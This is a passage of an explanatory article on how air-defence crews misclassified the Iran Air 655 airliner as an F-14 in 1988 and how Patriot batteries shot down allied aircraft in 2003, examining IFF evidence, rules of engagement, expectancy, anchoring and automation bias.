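# First classifications and expectancy in air-defence shootdowns of friendly and civilian aircraft

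## How does an air-defence crew decide what a radar contact is?

On 3 July 1988 the US Navy cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus with about 290 people aboard, over the Strait of Hormuz. The crew had labelled the climbing airliner an Iranian F-14 fighter. In March and April 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing all three airmen aboard. The Patriot system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which attacks radars by homing in on their emissions. The battery that hit the F/A-18 was firing at what the system had reported as a ballistic missile. Armed forces use the term fratricide for mistakenly destroying their own or allied forces.

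Air-defence crews seldom see what they shoot at. A radar measures where an object is and how it moves, and the crew then has to decide what the object is and whose it is. The engineering psychologist John Hawley, who draws on more than 35 years' experience with the Patriot system in *Patriot Wars* (2017), places both questions at the start of an engagement, before the crew asks whether the object is a valid target. The answer is a classification, a label such as friend, unknown, assumed enemy, or a type of aircraft or missile. Either a person or software may assign it.

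### From detection to the decision to fire

The fullest public record of the sequence comes from the *Vincennes*, so a ship like her is the example here. She was a cruiser built around Aegis, a combat system that links radar, computers and missiles. Her crew fought from the combat information center, a room of consoles whose operators the Navy calls watchstanders.

When an aircraft takes off from a coastal airfield some forty nautical miles away, the radar detects it and the computers open a track, the record of one moving object with its position, speed, altitude and label. They give the track a number, which the crew and the other ships on the data link use to refer to it. The number does not indicate the type of aircraft. Radar operators on the *Vincennes* could not judge the size of a contact from any angle, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the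 Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), so a wide-bodied airliner and a fighter looked alike. When a watchstander "hooks", or selects, a track, a small screen at the console shows its course, speed, altitude, range, bearing and transponder replies. The large screens in front of the *Vincennes*'s captain showed the track's position and a short text tag but could not show altitude in real time, so anyone who wanted it had to read it off a small screen or hear it from somebody who had.

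The next step is IFF (identification friend or foe), a radio query that an aircraft's transponder answers with a code. On the day of the shootdown, the cruiser's computers queried tracks five or more nautical miles away once a minute. The queries come in several modes, which documents from 1988 mostly number in Roman numerals and later ones in Arabic, so Mode II and Mode 2 are the same.

| Mode | Who carries it | What the reply contains | What a reply can establish |
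|---|---|---|---|
| Mode 1 (I) | Military aircraft | A short unencrypted code | Probably military, though anyone who learns the code can send it |
| Mode 2 (II) | Military aircraft | A longer unencrypted code, usually tied to one aircraft or unit | Probably military, with the same weakness |
| Mode 3 (III) | Civil and military aircraft | A four-digit code that air traffic control assigns | Which flight this is, if the crew can match the code to one |
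| Mode C | Civil and military aircraft | The aircraft's own altitude reading | Height |
| Mode 4 (IV) | US and allied military aircraft | A valid response to an encrypted query | Friendly |

Military and civilian aircraft both use Mode III, so a Mode III reply doesn't distinguish an Iranian fighter from an Airbus. A Mode II reply is more informative, because Airbus had never delivered an aircraft with that mode. But a query can pick up a transponder other than the one on the aircraft in question.

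Mode IV is the only mode that an enemy cannot easily imitate, but it identifies only friendly aircraft. In an exercise off the Philippines in May 1988, the *Vincennes* crew had to pick out seventeen US aircraft playing attackers from among other military flights and ordinary traffic. U.S. Department of Defense investigators recorded that the crew relied mainly on Mode IV to do this. In the Persian Gulf two months later, the hard problem was to tell an Iranian fighter from an Iranian airliner, and Mode IV could not help because neither aircraft could have answered in it.

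What, then, does a missing reply show? The odds that a contact is hostile should change by a ratio:

odds after silence = odds before × (chance that a hostile aircraft stays silent ÷ chance that a harmless one does)

If friendly transponders answer nearly every time, silence is strong evidence that a contact is hostile. But a friendly transponder may be broken, switched off or loaded with the wrong encryption key, and airliners have no Mode IV to answer with. The more often friendly and civilian aircraft fail to answer, the less silence should raise the odds that a contact is hostile. If they fail to answer as often as hostile aircraft do, silence should not change the odds at all. An attacker may stay silent, as Iranian F-4s did throughout a clash with US forces on 18 April 1988, but it may also answer in Mode III to pass as civil traffic, so a reply does not prove that a contact is harmless.

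Crews therefore also look at how the contact flies, but civilian and military aircraft overlap here too. The U.S. Department of Defense investigators put an Airbus's normal climbing speed at 350 to 370 knots. Iranian F-14s flew at 350 to 400 knots on patrol and reached 500 to 550 only when intercepting other aircraft, so a contact at 360 knots could be either. Altitude helps more, especially whether the contact is climbing or descending, because an attacker with unguided bombs has to come close and an airliner leaving an airport keeps climbing. Heading helps little when the ship lies near the line between two airports. Flight corridors also helped little in the Gulf, where eighteen commercial routes covered at least half of the navigable waters and both Iranian and Iraqi military aircraft had flown along them. Watchstanders also listened for the contact's own radar, but this check could fail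 because Iran had a large stock of Maverick missiles, which a pilot aims by television without using radar.

By this stage the track already has a label. Under the orders in force in the Gulf in 1988, every track that originated in Iran entered the system as "unknown assumed enemy". Flight 655 received that label because it took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that served both military and civil aircraft and had ten civil flights scheduled that day.

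Then the ship calls the aircraft and asks it to identify itself or turn away. US ships used two emergency frequencies, a military one and an international one that civil pilots were supposed to monitor. A briefing for ships arriving in the Gulf said of the military frequency that "Iranians won't answer nor will commercial aircraft". If that was right, silence on that frequency was about equally likely from either, and did not help the crew tell them apart. The international frequency was more useful, but the wording of the standard warnings did not make clear which aircraft a ship meant. Each ship had only one radio for the civil band, and switching it to an air traffic control frequency could take an hour. Locking a fire-control radar onto the aircraft is another recognised form of warning, but it alerts only pilots whose cockpits have a receiver for it, and airliners normally have none.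 Crews also had little practice with airliners. Of 150 challenges that US ships issued between 2 June and 2 July 1988, two went to commercial flights and 125 to Iranian military aircraft. In June 1988 a British Airways flight answered a challenge, turned as the ship directed, and came close to hitting another civil aircraft.

If the contact keeps coming, someone must decide whether to fire. On the *Vincennes*, only the captain and the tactical action officer, who directed the ship's fighting on his behalf, could release weapons. On 3 July 1988, the crew went from first detection to the decision to fire in about seven minutes.

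### Aegis in 1988 and Patriot in 2003

On the cruiser, people assigned the aircraft type. William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement of the U.S. Department of Defense report that nobody had advertised Aegis as able to identify the type of aircraft it tracked: "That decision is still a matter for human judgment". The software did attach some labels by rule, such as marking distant tracks at 1,150 knots or more as assumed enemy, but no airliner flies that fast.

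An identification supervisor queried transponders and announced the results. A tactical information coordinator kept the picture of tracks up to date and reported on it, and the ship's anti-air warfare coordinator ordered challenges and prepared missiles for firing. The force anti-air warfare coordinator, radio call sign "Golf Whiskey", was above them and advised the captain on the air threat. The tactical action officer directed the fight against surface vessels. The crew passed much of this information by voice over a shared internal circuit. The captain usually did not consult his own small screen, because he thought the operators were better trained to read theirs, and he let subordinates act unless he objected. A label spoken on the circuit could therefore reach everyone who would later have to judge the track, without any of them having looked at the evidence for it.

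According to CSIS's *Patriot*, a Patriot battery consists of a radar, an engagement control station, several launching stations and supporting vehicles. The crew work in the control station. According to Bertuccelli's *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (2004), a student presentation at MIT that relied in part on newspaper interviews, the tactical control officer identifies tracks and decides whether to engage them. A tactical control assistant helps with track information and fires the missile. Their display shows friendly tracks in green, unknown ones in amber and hostile ones in red. At battalion level, a tactical director oversees several batteries.

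The software classifies each track by comparing its speed, height and path with stored criteria for aircraft and for kinds of missile. It then works out which tracks are hostile and threatening and in what order to engage them. In semi-automatic mode it waits for the operator's command to fire. In automatic mode it fires unless the operator intervenes, which the U.S. Army field manual on Patriot operations allows for any such engagement. If the crew is inattentive, the system will therefore still fire in automatic mode but not in semi-automatic mode.

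Hawley traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an American anti-missile system of the 1970s whose computers were meant to fight off a nuclear attack at the edge of space, where few harmless objects fly. Patriot works lower down, among friendly aircraft and ambiguous tracks, and Hawley calls its engagement rules "brittle", meaning that they cannot reliably handle unusual cases. He also objects that the automatic mode gives operators few chances to influence an engagement short of stopping it. The Army still had reason to use it, because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to work through each step. Bertuccelli gives a flight time of three to four minutes for one Iraqi type, and his rough times for detection, verification and launch preparation total 50 to 100 seconds.

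The label also changes what other evidence means. Missiles carry no transponders, so once the software has classified a track as a missile, the crew should expect no IFF reply. On a track marked as an unknown aircraft, the lack of a reply would be a reason to keep trying to identify it.

### Rules of engagement

Rules of engagement are the orders that set when a crew may fire. In the Gulf in 1988, they required positive identification of an aircraft before a ship engaged it. According to the U.S. Department of Defense report, the only exception was an aircraft that committed a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent. The second condition matters more because the crew has to infer intent. Commanders had tightened the guidance after an Iraqi aircraft struck the frigate USS *Stark* in May 1987, and told captains that they need not wait for an attacker to shoot first. A regional order stated,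 "We do not want, nor intend, to absorb a first attack."

That order listed ways to attract a pilot's attention if he ignored the radio, including flares, searchlights and warning shots. It also warned captains that the most serious threat was a suicide attack, most likely by a craft that behaved normally until the last moment. This warning makes an innocent aircraft harder to clear, because ordinary behaviour counts for less in its favour.

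Patriot units answer to the Air Force for permission to fire. The U.S. Army's *Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations* (1997) told them to expect tight central control whenever friendly air forces held air superiority, to prevent fratricide. It distinguished positive control, which depends heavily on electronic identification, from procedural control, which depends on rules laid down in advance, and recommended a mixture. It also recommended "management by exception", under which higher controllers step in to stop prohibited engagements rather than direct each one. Self-defence is an exception to these arrangements. Hawley points out that engaging the Tornado was a permissible act of self-defence against what the system had classified as an anti-radiation missile. The software's label was enough to bring the track within the exception, whereas in the Gulf a captain first had to judge that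 an aircraft meant harm.

### Expectancy, anchoring and automation bias

Writers on these shootdowns use several easily confused psychological terms for how a label or warning can affect a crew.

Expectancy is a belief about what is likely to appear that influences what a person perceives or reports. An operator who has just heard that enemy fighters are taking off may hear the word "fighter" in a garbled message that did not contain it. The *Vincennes* investigation used the narrower term "scenario fulfilment" for misreading data as fitting a scenario one already believes.

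Anchoring means adjusting a first estimate or judgement too little when later evidence arrives. Suppose a watchstander thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that a track is a fighter rather than an airliner, which is odds of four to one. He then gets evidence that is ten times as likely if the track is an airliner as if it is a fighter. The odds should fall to 0.4 to one, or about 29 per cent. If he reads the evidence correctly but lowers his estimate only to 60 per cent, he has anchored. If the evidence had been only one and a half times as likely for an airliner, the right estimate would have been about 73 per cent, so a small adjustment would have been correct. Keeping a first label is therefore not proof of anchoring unless the strength of the later evidence is known.

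Automation bias is following a machine's output instead of checking it against other evidence. For example, a Patriot operator might see a red symbol and approve the shot without asking the system for the track's flight history, one of the checks Bertuccelli lists. Hawley uses the term "automation misuse" for unwarranted trust in and reliance on automation, including the habits of a whole organisation as well as a single operator's lapse.

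Expectancy leads a crew to misperceive or misreport the evidence. With anchoring, the crew receives the evidence intact but adjusts its judgement too little, and with automation bias, an operator never consults the evidence. A software label can set off any of these errors, so telling them apart requires knowing what each person looked at and when. For the *Vincennes*, U.S. Department of Defense analysts could reconstruct from the ship's tapes which tracks many of the operators had hooked, second by second, but the system kept no recoverable record of what the captain, the tactical action officer and Golf Whiskey did at their own consoles.

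## How did Iran Air 655 come to be labelled an F-14?

U.S. Department of Defense investigators reconstructed Flight 655's seven minutes from tapes and the crew's memories, which often disagree. Analysts at the Naval Surface Warfare Center in Virginia read the cruiser's data tapes, which held the radar track, the transponder replies the system had attached to it, and most operators' button presses. Recorders had also taped the ship's radio nets. The rest came from the crew, in interviews and hearings that ended sixteen days after the shootdown. Nets 15 and 16, the internal circuits on which watchstanders spoke to one another, were not taped, so the announcement that labelled the track an F-14 is known only from what people remembered. The investigators also had to estimate when some remembered events happened, so their order is uncertain.

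### What the crew expected on 3 July

When the airliner took off, the *Vincennes* was fighting small boats from Iran's Revolutionary Guard. At about 0615Z (Greenwich time, three and a half hours behind Bandar Abbas), one of the boats had fired towards the cruiser's helicopter. Cox (2018), in *The Fog of War*, a history written for the Navy, thinks this was probably a warning burst. Captain William Rogers took his ship and the frigate USS *Elmer Montgomery* towards the boats at high speed, crossing into Iranian waters, and both ships opened fire at about 0643Z. They were still fighting after the airliner took off. At 0650Z a round jammed in one of the cruiser's two main guns, and the ship turned hard at 30 knots to aim the other, which threw books and loose equipment off the desks in the combat information center.

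The crew knew that Iranian aircraft had joined such a fight before. During the clash of 18 April, in the same waters, eleven Iranian F-4s took off from Bandar Abbas, and USS *Wainwright* damaged one that kept closing after repeated warnings. On 25 June Iran moved at least one F-14, and possibly three, to the same airfield. F-14s flew a patrol from there every day up to 2 July. On three of the last four days the patrol began at about 0700Z, and Flight 655 took off close to that time, at 0647Z. Intelligence staff had also warned of Iranian retaliation for recent Iraqi victories and of an unusual attack over the 4 July weekend, and crews in the Gulf remembered the attack on USS *Stark*.

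An F-14 was not an obvious danger to a ship. A message to the *Vincennes* on 26 June described the newly arrived F-14s as a threat to allied aircraft. Cox writes that analysts had no intelligence that Iran had fitted F-14s with air-to-surface missiles and only judged it possible. Still, the ship had received reports of Iranian projects to adapt other fighters to attack shipping. According to General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, who reviewed the investigation, Golf Whiskey admitted that the holiday warning, the F-14 deployment and the gunfight had influenced his judgement. This is expectancy as defined earlier, and it was in place before the airliner took off.

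### Unknown, assumed enemy

At 0647Z the cruiser's radar picked up an aircraft over the runway at Bandar Abbas, 47 nautical miles away and at 900 feet. Its transponder was sending Mode III code 6760, which the airport's tower had assigned to the pilot. As the aircraft crossed the coast, a watchstander responsible for detecting and tracking air contacts labelled it "unknown assumed enemy". He had no discretion, because a standing order required that label for tracks from Iran.

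The label therefore recorded only where the aircraft had come from. An Iranian P-3 patrol plane to the west already carried the "assumed enemy" label, and a C-130 transport that took off about seven minutes after the airliner received it too. Anyone who took "enemy" as a separate finding about the aircraft would have counted its point of departure twice. Under the order, an Iranian airliner also started as an enemy and needed some positive sign to be classified as anything else. Crowe accepted this in his endorsement of the U.S. Department of Defense report, writing that Rogers had every right to connect the contact with the gunboats "until proved otherwise".

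At 0648Z the *Vincennes* crew challenged the P-3 on both distress frequencies, and the P-3's crew answered that they were on a search mission and would stay away. A minute later the *Vincennes* began calling Flight 655, which never replied. Rogers later gave that silence as one of his reasons for firing. The P-3's prompt answer may have made the airliner's silence seem more suspicious, although an airline pilot busy with take-off and air traffic control had more reason to miss a call than a military crew on patrol.

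The aircraft's track number also changed at 0648Z. The *Vincennes* had assigned it 4474, but the frigate USS *Sides*, which shared radar data with the cruiser, had reported it as 4131. The cruiser's system matched the two tracks and kept 4131. The number 4474 was later reassigned to a US Navy jet over the Gulf of Oman, which is one proposed explanation for the false altitude reports.

### The Mode II reply

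The identification supervisor gave the aircraft its next label. He testified that he saw two replies, Mode III 6675 and Mode II 1100, on his remote control indicator, a readout separate from his console's main display. The ship had intelligence that Iranian F-14s used Mode II code 1100. He announced the code and a possible F-14 to all stations on the internal circuit.

Flight 655 did not send that reply. It had only a civil transponder, and the data tapes show that from take-off until the missiles struck, the system's automatic queries drew only Mode III 6760 replies, with altitude readings. The two displays could differ because the system matched each reply to a track before showing it on the main display. The remote indicator showed any reply from the distance the operator had chosen, whether or not the system had matched it to a track.

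The operator chose that distance with a range gate, a window that admits replies from only one stretch of range. The gate did not follow a selected aircraft, so he had to move it by hand. The investigators found that the supervisor had selected the track as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. In that time the aircraft moved several miles towards the ship while the gate stayed over the airfield, so he was reading replies from the airfield instead of the airliner.

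The airliner's course made the mistake easier. It was flying almost straight at the cruiser, and its bearing from the ship was 025 degrees both at take-off and three minutes later, so an identification query aimed at the aircraft was also aimed at the airfield behind it.

An aircraft parked 47 miles away is normally below a ship's radio horizon. That morning, however, a layer of air near the sea was trapping radio waves and carrying them far beyond the horizon, an effect called ducting. The Joint Electronic Warfare Center in Texas concluded from the ship's weather readings that a strong duct reached up to about 485 feet and would have greatly extended the range of both the cruiser's radar and its transponder-query equipment. The data tapes confirmed that the radar was ducting. A query could therefore reach a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, and the aircraft's Mode II reply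 could return through the open gate.

This is the most likely explanation, but it is unproven. Nobody has a recording of the reply, and nobody identified the aircraft that sent it. The investigators thought it could have been a C-130, an F-4 or an F-14 on the ground, while Cox thinks an F-14 is most likely. If Cox is right, the reply did come from an F-14, though a parked one. But if all three types could have sent that code, it was a poor guide to aircraft type. The investigators also considered a misreading, since the C-130 that took off later was sending 11 in Mode I, which looks something like 1100 in Mode II. That aircraft left the ground only as the cruiser fired, though its transponder may have been on earlier, as the airliner's was. Technicians also found a fault in the query antenna, which they judged minor but which could occasionally have let in replies from off to one side.

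Other watchstanders also remembered a Mode II reply, but their accounts conflict. The man tracking air contacts remembered seeing it once, on his remote indicator, when the aircraft was 20 miles away, about two minutes after it had been labelled an F-14. An air controller remembered seeing Mode II 1100 on his main display, but the tapes show that the system never held a Mode II reply for this track, so it could not have appeared there. He and the identification supervisor both remembered the Mode III code as 6675, when it was 6760 throughout. Two people are unlikely to make the same four-digit error independently. One had probably picked up the number from the other, or both from the talk around them, so the second memory adds little to the first. The investigators attributed the wrong codes to imperfect recall.

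The supervisor's timing is also doubtful. He placed the reply three to four minutes before the engagement, with the aircraft at 9,000 feet. The tapes show the aircraft at about 6,000 feet in the minute when the F-14 report went out, and it did not pass 9,000 feet until 0652Z. If the misplaced gate produced the reply during those 90 seconds, he saw it earlier than he remembered, within about the first two minutes of the flight.

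The supervisor may already have been expecting a fighter when he read the code. The tactical information coordinator remembered hearing, at about 0647Z, that a possible F-4 had taken off. On the voice tape he passes on the codeword "Padre", apparently the term for that aircraft. Golf Whiskey and the talker on the civil distress frequency remembered a report of F-14s from the ship's signals intelligence room. The man on duty there denied making one, but the investigators thought the room had probably given the first alert. Crist gave weight to the denial and traced the identification to the supervisor.

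If talk of fighters began before the supervisor read the ambiguous box, he read it with a fighter in mind. If the talk began after his announcement, others had heard him and later credited what he said to a room with better sources. The taped "Padre" suggests that some talk of fighters came early, though it was about a different fighter.

### From "possible F-14" to "Iranian F-14"

The word "possible" was dropped from the label within about a minute. The table traces the label from one place to the next. The wording in the first row comes from the data tapes, and entries marked "testimony" rest on memory alone.

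| Time | Where the label appeared | Wording | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0647Z | The system's entry for the track | "Unknown assumed enemy" | Data tape |
| 0650Z | Internal circuit, from the identification supervisor | Mode II 1100, possible F-14 | Testimony |
| 0650Z | Air-defence radio net, from the tactical information coordinator | "Astro", the codeword for an F-14 | Voice tape |
| 0650Z | Large screen display | A tag reading F-14 | Testimony |
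| 0650Z | Command net, from Golf Whiskey to the task force commander | Inbound Iranian F-14 | Voice tape |
| 0651Z | Warning on the military distress frequency | "Iranian fighter" | Voice tape |
| 0651Z | Warning on the civil distress frequency | "Unidentified aircraft" | Voice tape |
| 0652Z | Warning on the military distress frequency | "Iranian F-14" | Voice tape |
| 0652Z | Warning on the civil distress frequency | "Unknown aircraft" | Voice tape |

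Net 15, the internal circuit that carried the announcement, was meant for the captain and the coordinators of each kind of warfare. On 3 July the identification supervisor, the radar operators and others had also plugged into it, so the announcement reached more people than intended. The load degraded the sound so badly that the crew had to switch back and forth between nets 15 and 16. A short, alarming phrase was more likely to get through on such a circuit than a longer qualification.

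The label was applied unevenly in the warnings. In the same minute, the talker on the military frequency addressed an Iranian fighter, while the talker on the civil frequency told the aircraft "Your identity is not known". Both gave its course and speed correctly. Even an airline pilot who heard the military warnings had no reason to think they were meant for him.

At 0651Z Golf Whiskey told Rear Admiral Anthony Less, who commanded the task force from a ship in Bahrain, that the *Vincennes* intended to engage the F-14 at 20 miles unless it turned away. Less agreed but told the ship to warn the aircraft first. He had no way of checking the identification. His staff's data link was not working, so he could not see the track, and the airline timetables were in a different office. He later gave three reasons for agreeing, the first being that the *Vincennes* had identified the aircraft as an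 F-14, so his approval gave the label an admiral's authority but added no new evidence.

A similar loop involved the aircraft carrier USS *Forrestal*. When the tactical information coordinator reported the F-14 and the P-3 to the carrier, its crew replied that they held both tracks, which could have sounded like confirmation. But the early-warning aircraft launched from the carrier never detected track 4131 with its own radar and had it only from the data link.

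Golf Whiskey was the officer on the cruiser best placed to question the label, because the change to the watch organisation that put him there had left the ship's anti-air warfare coordinator working largely as a console operator. But he was also the ship's talker on the command net, so he was broadcasting the identification he might otherwise have checked. The U.S. Department of Defense investigators thought this double duty had reduced his ability to judge the aircraft's identity for himself.

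The cruiser's crew kept the F-14 label after the shootdown. At 0719Z they reported that they had shot down an F-14. By 1445Z Less's staff were calling the aircraft a probable F-14 and knew that Iran Air 655 was overdue at Dubai. The cruiser's detailed report, sent at 1630Z, still identified the aircraft as an F-14, with Mode II 1100 and the mistaken Mode III code of 6675.

### What became of the contrary evidence

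The timetable could have identified the track as Flight 655. The task force had first sent its ships civil flight times on 28 June, five days before the shootdown. The message listed Flight 655 as leaving Bandar Abbas at 0950 local time, or 0620Z, every Tuesday and Sunday, and 3 July was a Sunday. The flight left 27 minutes late. The identification supervisor said he looked at the schedule when the track first appeared, but he still reported a possible F-14. In Cox's account, the anti-air warfare coordinator had a sailor check, and the sailor found no matching flight. Cox blames the dark room, the time zones and the late departure.

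The time difference could have misled a reader whether or not they converted the times. Cox's times run three hours ahead of Greenwich, half an hour behind Iranian time, and on that clock the airliner took off at 0947, three minutes before the printed departure time of 0950. A reader who did not convert would have found an almost perfect match. One who converted correctly would have found the flight nearly half an hour late, and may have ruled it out for that reason. That would have been a mistake, because airliners often leave late and no other civil flight was due out of Bandar Abbas until 1240 local time, so the reader needed to check whether the morning flight had left yet.

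The tactical information coordinator testified that he queried the aircraft again after the Mode II report and got only Mode III. An F-14 that had just answered in Mode II should normally do so again, so this was evidence against the F-14 label. It did not rule out an F-14, because fighters also send Mode III and a pilot can switch a mode off. As far as the record shows, the people who had heard the Mode II report never learned of the second result. At 0651Z the coordinator was still telling the *Forrestal* that the track was an F-14.

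One officer correctly suspected that the aircraft was commercial. At about 0651Z he saw it climbing slowly through 8,000 or 9,000 feet, jumped up and told Rogers and Golf Whiskey it was a "possible COMAIR" (commercial aircraft). Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge the remark, but the investigators' timeline contains no order or question in response. The remark was as tentative as the supervisor's "possible F-14", but nobody put it on the large screen or sent it over a net.

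The large screen in front of Golf Whiskey also hid evidence that the aircraft was an airliner, because it showed the 20-mile-wide air corridor as a single line. The aircraft stayed inside the corridor and was between three and four miles from its centre when the missiles struck. Rogers believed from experience in the Gulf that airliners kept exactly to the centreline, so he counted the small offset as a sign that the aircraft was not an airliner.

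The absence of fighter radar emissions had more effect. None of the three US ships detected any radar from the aircraft. Crist found that Golf Whiskey asked to engage at 20 miles and that Rogers held off because the electronic evidence did not match. That delay lasted more than a minute, a large part of the time available. But Rogers also knew that an F-14 could fly "cold-nose", with its radar off, so he could treat the silence as compatible with either a fighter or an airliner. The silence wasn't clear evidence for an airliner either, because the Airbus carried a weather radar that the ships did not detect. The investigators thought its narrow beam, pointing upwards as the aircraft climbed, would have been hard to pick up.

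Golf Whiskey drew a more doubtful inference from silence. One of the reasons he listed for judging the aircraft a threat was that the signals intelligence room had sent nothing to contradict the F-14 report, which he believed had come from that room. If the man on duty there was telling the truth, the room never made the report, and Golf Whiskey counted its failure to withdraw the report as support.

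By 0653Z the aircraft was 16 miles away, above 11,000 feet and still climbing, but watchstanders were about to report that it was descending. When Rogers turned the firing key at 0654:05Z, the system's entry for the track still showed Mode III 6760 and no Mode II.

### What the crew of USS *Sides* saw

The *Sides* was about 18 miles north-east of the *Vincennes*, and her crew tracked the same aircraft from 0647Z. Several of them remembered a steady climb and, correctly, a Mode III code beginning with 67. At about 0651Z one operator challenged the aircraft, read an altitude of 7,000 feet and a code of 6707, and judged it to be a "HAJ" flight, the crews' nickname for the regular airline service from Bandar Abbas across the Gulf. A second operator remembered that judgement and said the two of them had reported it to the ship's tactical action officer, who did not remember hearing it. Another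 man described growing excitement in the *Sides*'s combat information center, with people shouting about a commercial aircraft.

The correct identification was available on the *Sides*, but it was lost there too. Her crew's memories need the same caution as those of the cruiser's crew. Her tactical action officer remembered the aircraft at about 10,000 feet as it left Bandar Abbas, but the *Vincennes*'s tapes recorded it at 2,500 feet.

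Accounts of what her captain, Commander David Carlson, concluded differ slightly. Cox writes that Carlson had his missile radar lock on to the aircraft to see whether it would react, as a fighter probably would. It did not react, and because it was also climbing gradually and giving off no F-14 emissions, he took it for an airliner. According to the testimony in the U.S. Department of Defense report, he judged only that the aircraft was no threat, because of how far from the *Sides* it would pass, what an F-14 could do against ships, the lack of emissions, and precedent. He then turned his attention to the P-3. What an F-14 could do against ships would matter only if he thought the aircraft might be one. The testimony is the safer source because it dates from the weeks after the shootdown, while Cox wrote thirty years later.

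Comparing the two ships doesn't isolate the effect of the F-14 label. The crew of the *Sides* had the same Mode III replies and the same climb, and they heard the *Vincennes* call the aircraft an F-14 on the command net. But they had no Mode II reading, they were not in a gunfight, and the aircraft was crossing their position instead of flying at them. Any of these differences could explain why the aircraft alarmed them less. According to Cox, Carlson assumed that the cruiser's Aegis radar gave it a better picture than his own, and he did not send it his assessment.

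## Why did watchstanders report that a climbing airliner was descending?

Iran Air 655 climbed from take-off until the first missile hit it. U.S. Department of Defense investigators had two separate measurements of the climb on the *Vincennes*'s data tapes. The cruiser's radar showed the aircraft at 6,160 feet when it was 34 nautical miles away, 9,200 at 22 miles, 12,370 at 12 miles and 13,500 at impact, 8 miles from the ship. The airliner's transponder also reported altitude in Mode C, and those figures rose steadily to 12,900 feet just before impact. The aircraft's speed rose gradually from 334 knots at 34 miles to 385 when the ship fired its missiles.

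Yet several watchstanders remembered a descent. Golf Whiskey, who advised the captain on the air threat, told him as fact that the aircraft was descending fast towards the ship and gaining speed.

### What the crew remembered

Most of the crew's figures come from hearings held ten to sixteen days after the shootdown. The table compares some of them with the data tapes. Distances are in nautical miles.

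| Watchstander | What he remembered | What the tapes recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Golf Whiskey | 9,800 feet at 38 to 40 miles | 2,500 feet at 44 miles, 6,160 at 34 |
| Man tracking air contacts | 12,000 feet at 25 miles, then falling to 7,800 at 10 miles | 8,400 feet at 25 miles, 12,950 at 10 |
| Tactical information coordinator | 11,000 feet at 15 miles, then 10,000 and falling at 10 miles | About 11,400 feet at 15 miles, 12,950 at 10 |
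| Air controller | 7,700 feet at 15 miles | About 11,000 feet |
| Talker on the civil distress frequency | 7,800 feet and 450 knots at about the time USS *Sides* gave a warning | 11,000 to 12,000 feet, 371 to 382 knots |
| Identification supervisor | 7,800 feet, descending, 445 knots, about a minute before launch | About 12,000 feet, climbing, 380 knots |
| Ship's anti-air warfare coordinator | 6,000 to 7,000 feet at the engagement | 12,370 to 12,950 feet |

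The altitudes that watchstanders remembered tend to be too high early on and too low later. Only the tactical information coordinator's figure at 15 miles is close to the actual altitude.

The taped radio warnings are a better guide to what the crew were reading at the time. On the military frequency, the talker gave the aircraft's altitude as 4,000 feet, then 7,000, then 9,000. His colleague on the civil frequency gave 7,000 and then 10,000. The later figures matched the system's data. In the last military warning, the talker also correctly gave the speed as 385 knots, and talk of the missile launch is audible in the background.

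The military talker was also the man tracking air contacts, so the tape can be used to check his memory. He remembered the aircraft at 12,000 feet when it was 25 miles away, but he gave 9,000 feet in the warning he sent shortly afterwards. He also remembered giving speeds about 100 knots lower than those in the warnings on the civil frequency, but the two sets were almost identical. He testified with some distress, and said of the 7,800 feet, "That, I haven't been able to get out of my mind".

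### When the reports began

The investigators judged that the ranges and altitudes reported to the captain over the internal circuit were correct until about 0653:45Z, when the airliner was some 15 miles away. He turned the firing key at 0654:05Z. Crowe wrote that 20 to 30 seconds passed between the first report of falling altitude and the decision to fire. Crist, however, writes that Golf Whiskey told the captain of a rapid descent during "the final minute and forty seconds". The internal circuits were not taped, so there is no recording to check these accounts against.

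The tactical information coordinator made most of the reports. He testified that he reported a descent when the airliner was 11 miles away, possibly again at 10 miles, and at 9 miles as the missiles left. On the data tapes, the airliner was 12 miles away at 0654:00Z and 10 miles away when the first missile left at 0654:22Z, so his distances seem to be about a mile too short. If his "11 miles" was really 12, he made his first report only about five seconds before the captain turned the key. Rogers and Golf Whiskey both remembered hearing of a descent before the decision, so there must have been an earlier report, unless they too remembered a later report as an earlier one.

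### Scenario fulfilment

Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, asked for medical help when he saw how much the testimony differed from the tapes. The Navy sent a psychiatrist and a physiologist, who reached Bahrain after the hearings ended. Fogarty asked them whether the situation had affected the crew's ability to perceive and pass on the data in front of them. The investigation's opinions draw heavily on their answer.

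On the medical team's account, the report of a Mode II reply convinced the tactical information coordinator and the identification supervisor that the aircraft was an F-14. It was closing on the ship and ignoring warnings. The team wrote that under stress "the mind may reject incongruent data" and misperceive the rest in a way that keeps the picture consistent. Because an attacking fighter would be expected to dive rather than climb steadily, the team argued, the tactical information coordinator distorted the data without knowing it. He also thought the ship's anti-air warfare coordinator was inexperienced and weak and began to act as leader himself, which, on this account, is why the others accepted his reports.

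Crist found support for this in the behaviour of the coordinator, who testified that he used every gap on the circuit to keep the senior officers informed because he feared the gunboats were making them forget the aircraft. Towards the end he was reportedly yelling. The direction of the errors also fits, since the late figures put the aircraft lower than it was and two of them overstate its speed.

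Expectancy explains the timing less well. The coordinator had been calling the track an F-14 since 0650Z, and more than three minutes later he still had its altitude nearly right. Believing it was a fighter was therefore not enough to distort his reading, and something else must have changed in the last half-minute. Stress may have passed some threshold as the range closed, but the record contains no measure of it.

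The reported speeds are also hard to explain by expectancy. 445 knots would be an odd speed for a watchstander to imagine in an attack, since it falls between an Iranian F-14's usual patrol and intercept speeds. It seems more likely that somebody had read the number.

Crist also reached the diagnosis largely by elimination. He reasoned that the coordinator could not have been reporting from his console, which would have shown a steady climb, and that scenario fulfilment was the most reasonable explanation left. That inference depends on how well the alternatives were ruled out. The medical team wrote more cautiously that the concept "could" be seen as applying.

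### The reused track number

Another possible explanation is that somebody read out correct figures for the wrong aircraft. The airliner's track number had changed from 4474 to 4131 at 0648Z. Three minutes later the British warship HMS *Manchester* joined the data link and transmitted 4474 as the track number of a friendly strike aircraft over the Gulf of Oman, 100 to 120 miles to the south-east. Anyone on the *Vincennes* who still called up 4474 for the airliner would have got the strike aircraft's figures instead.

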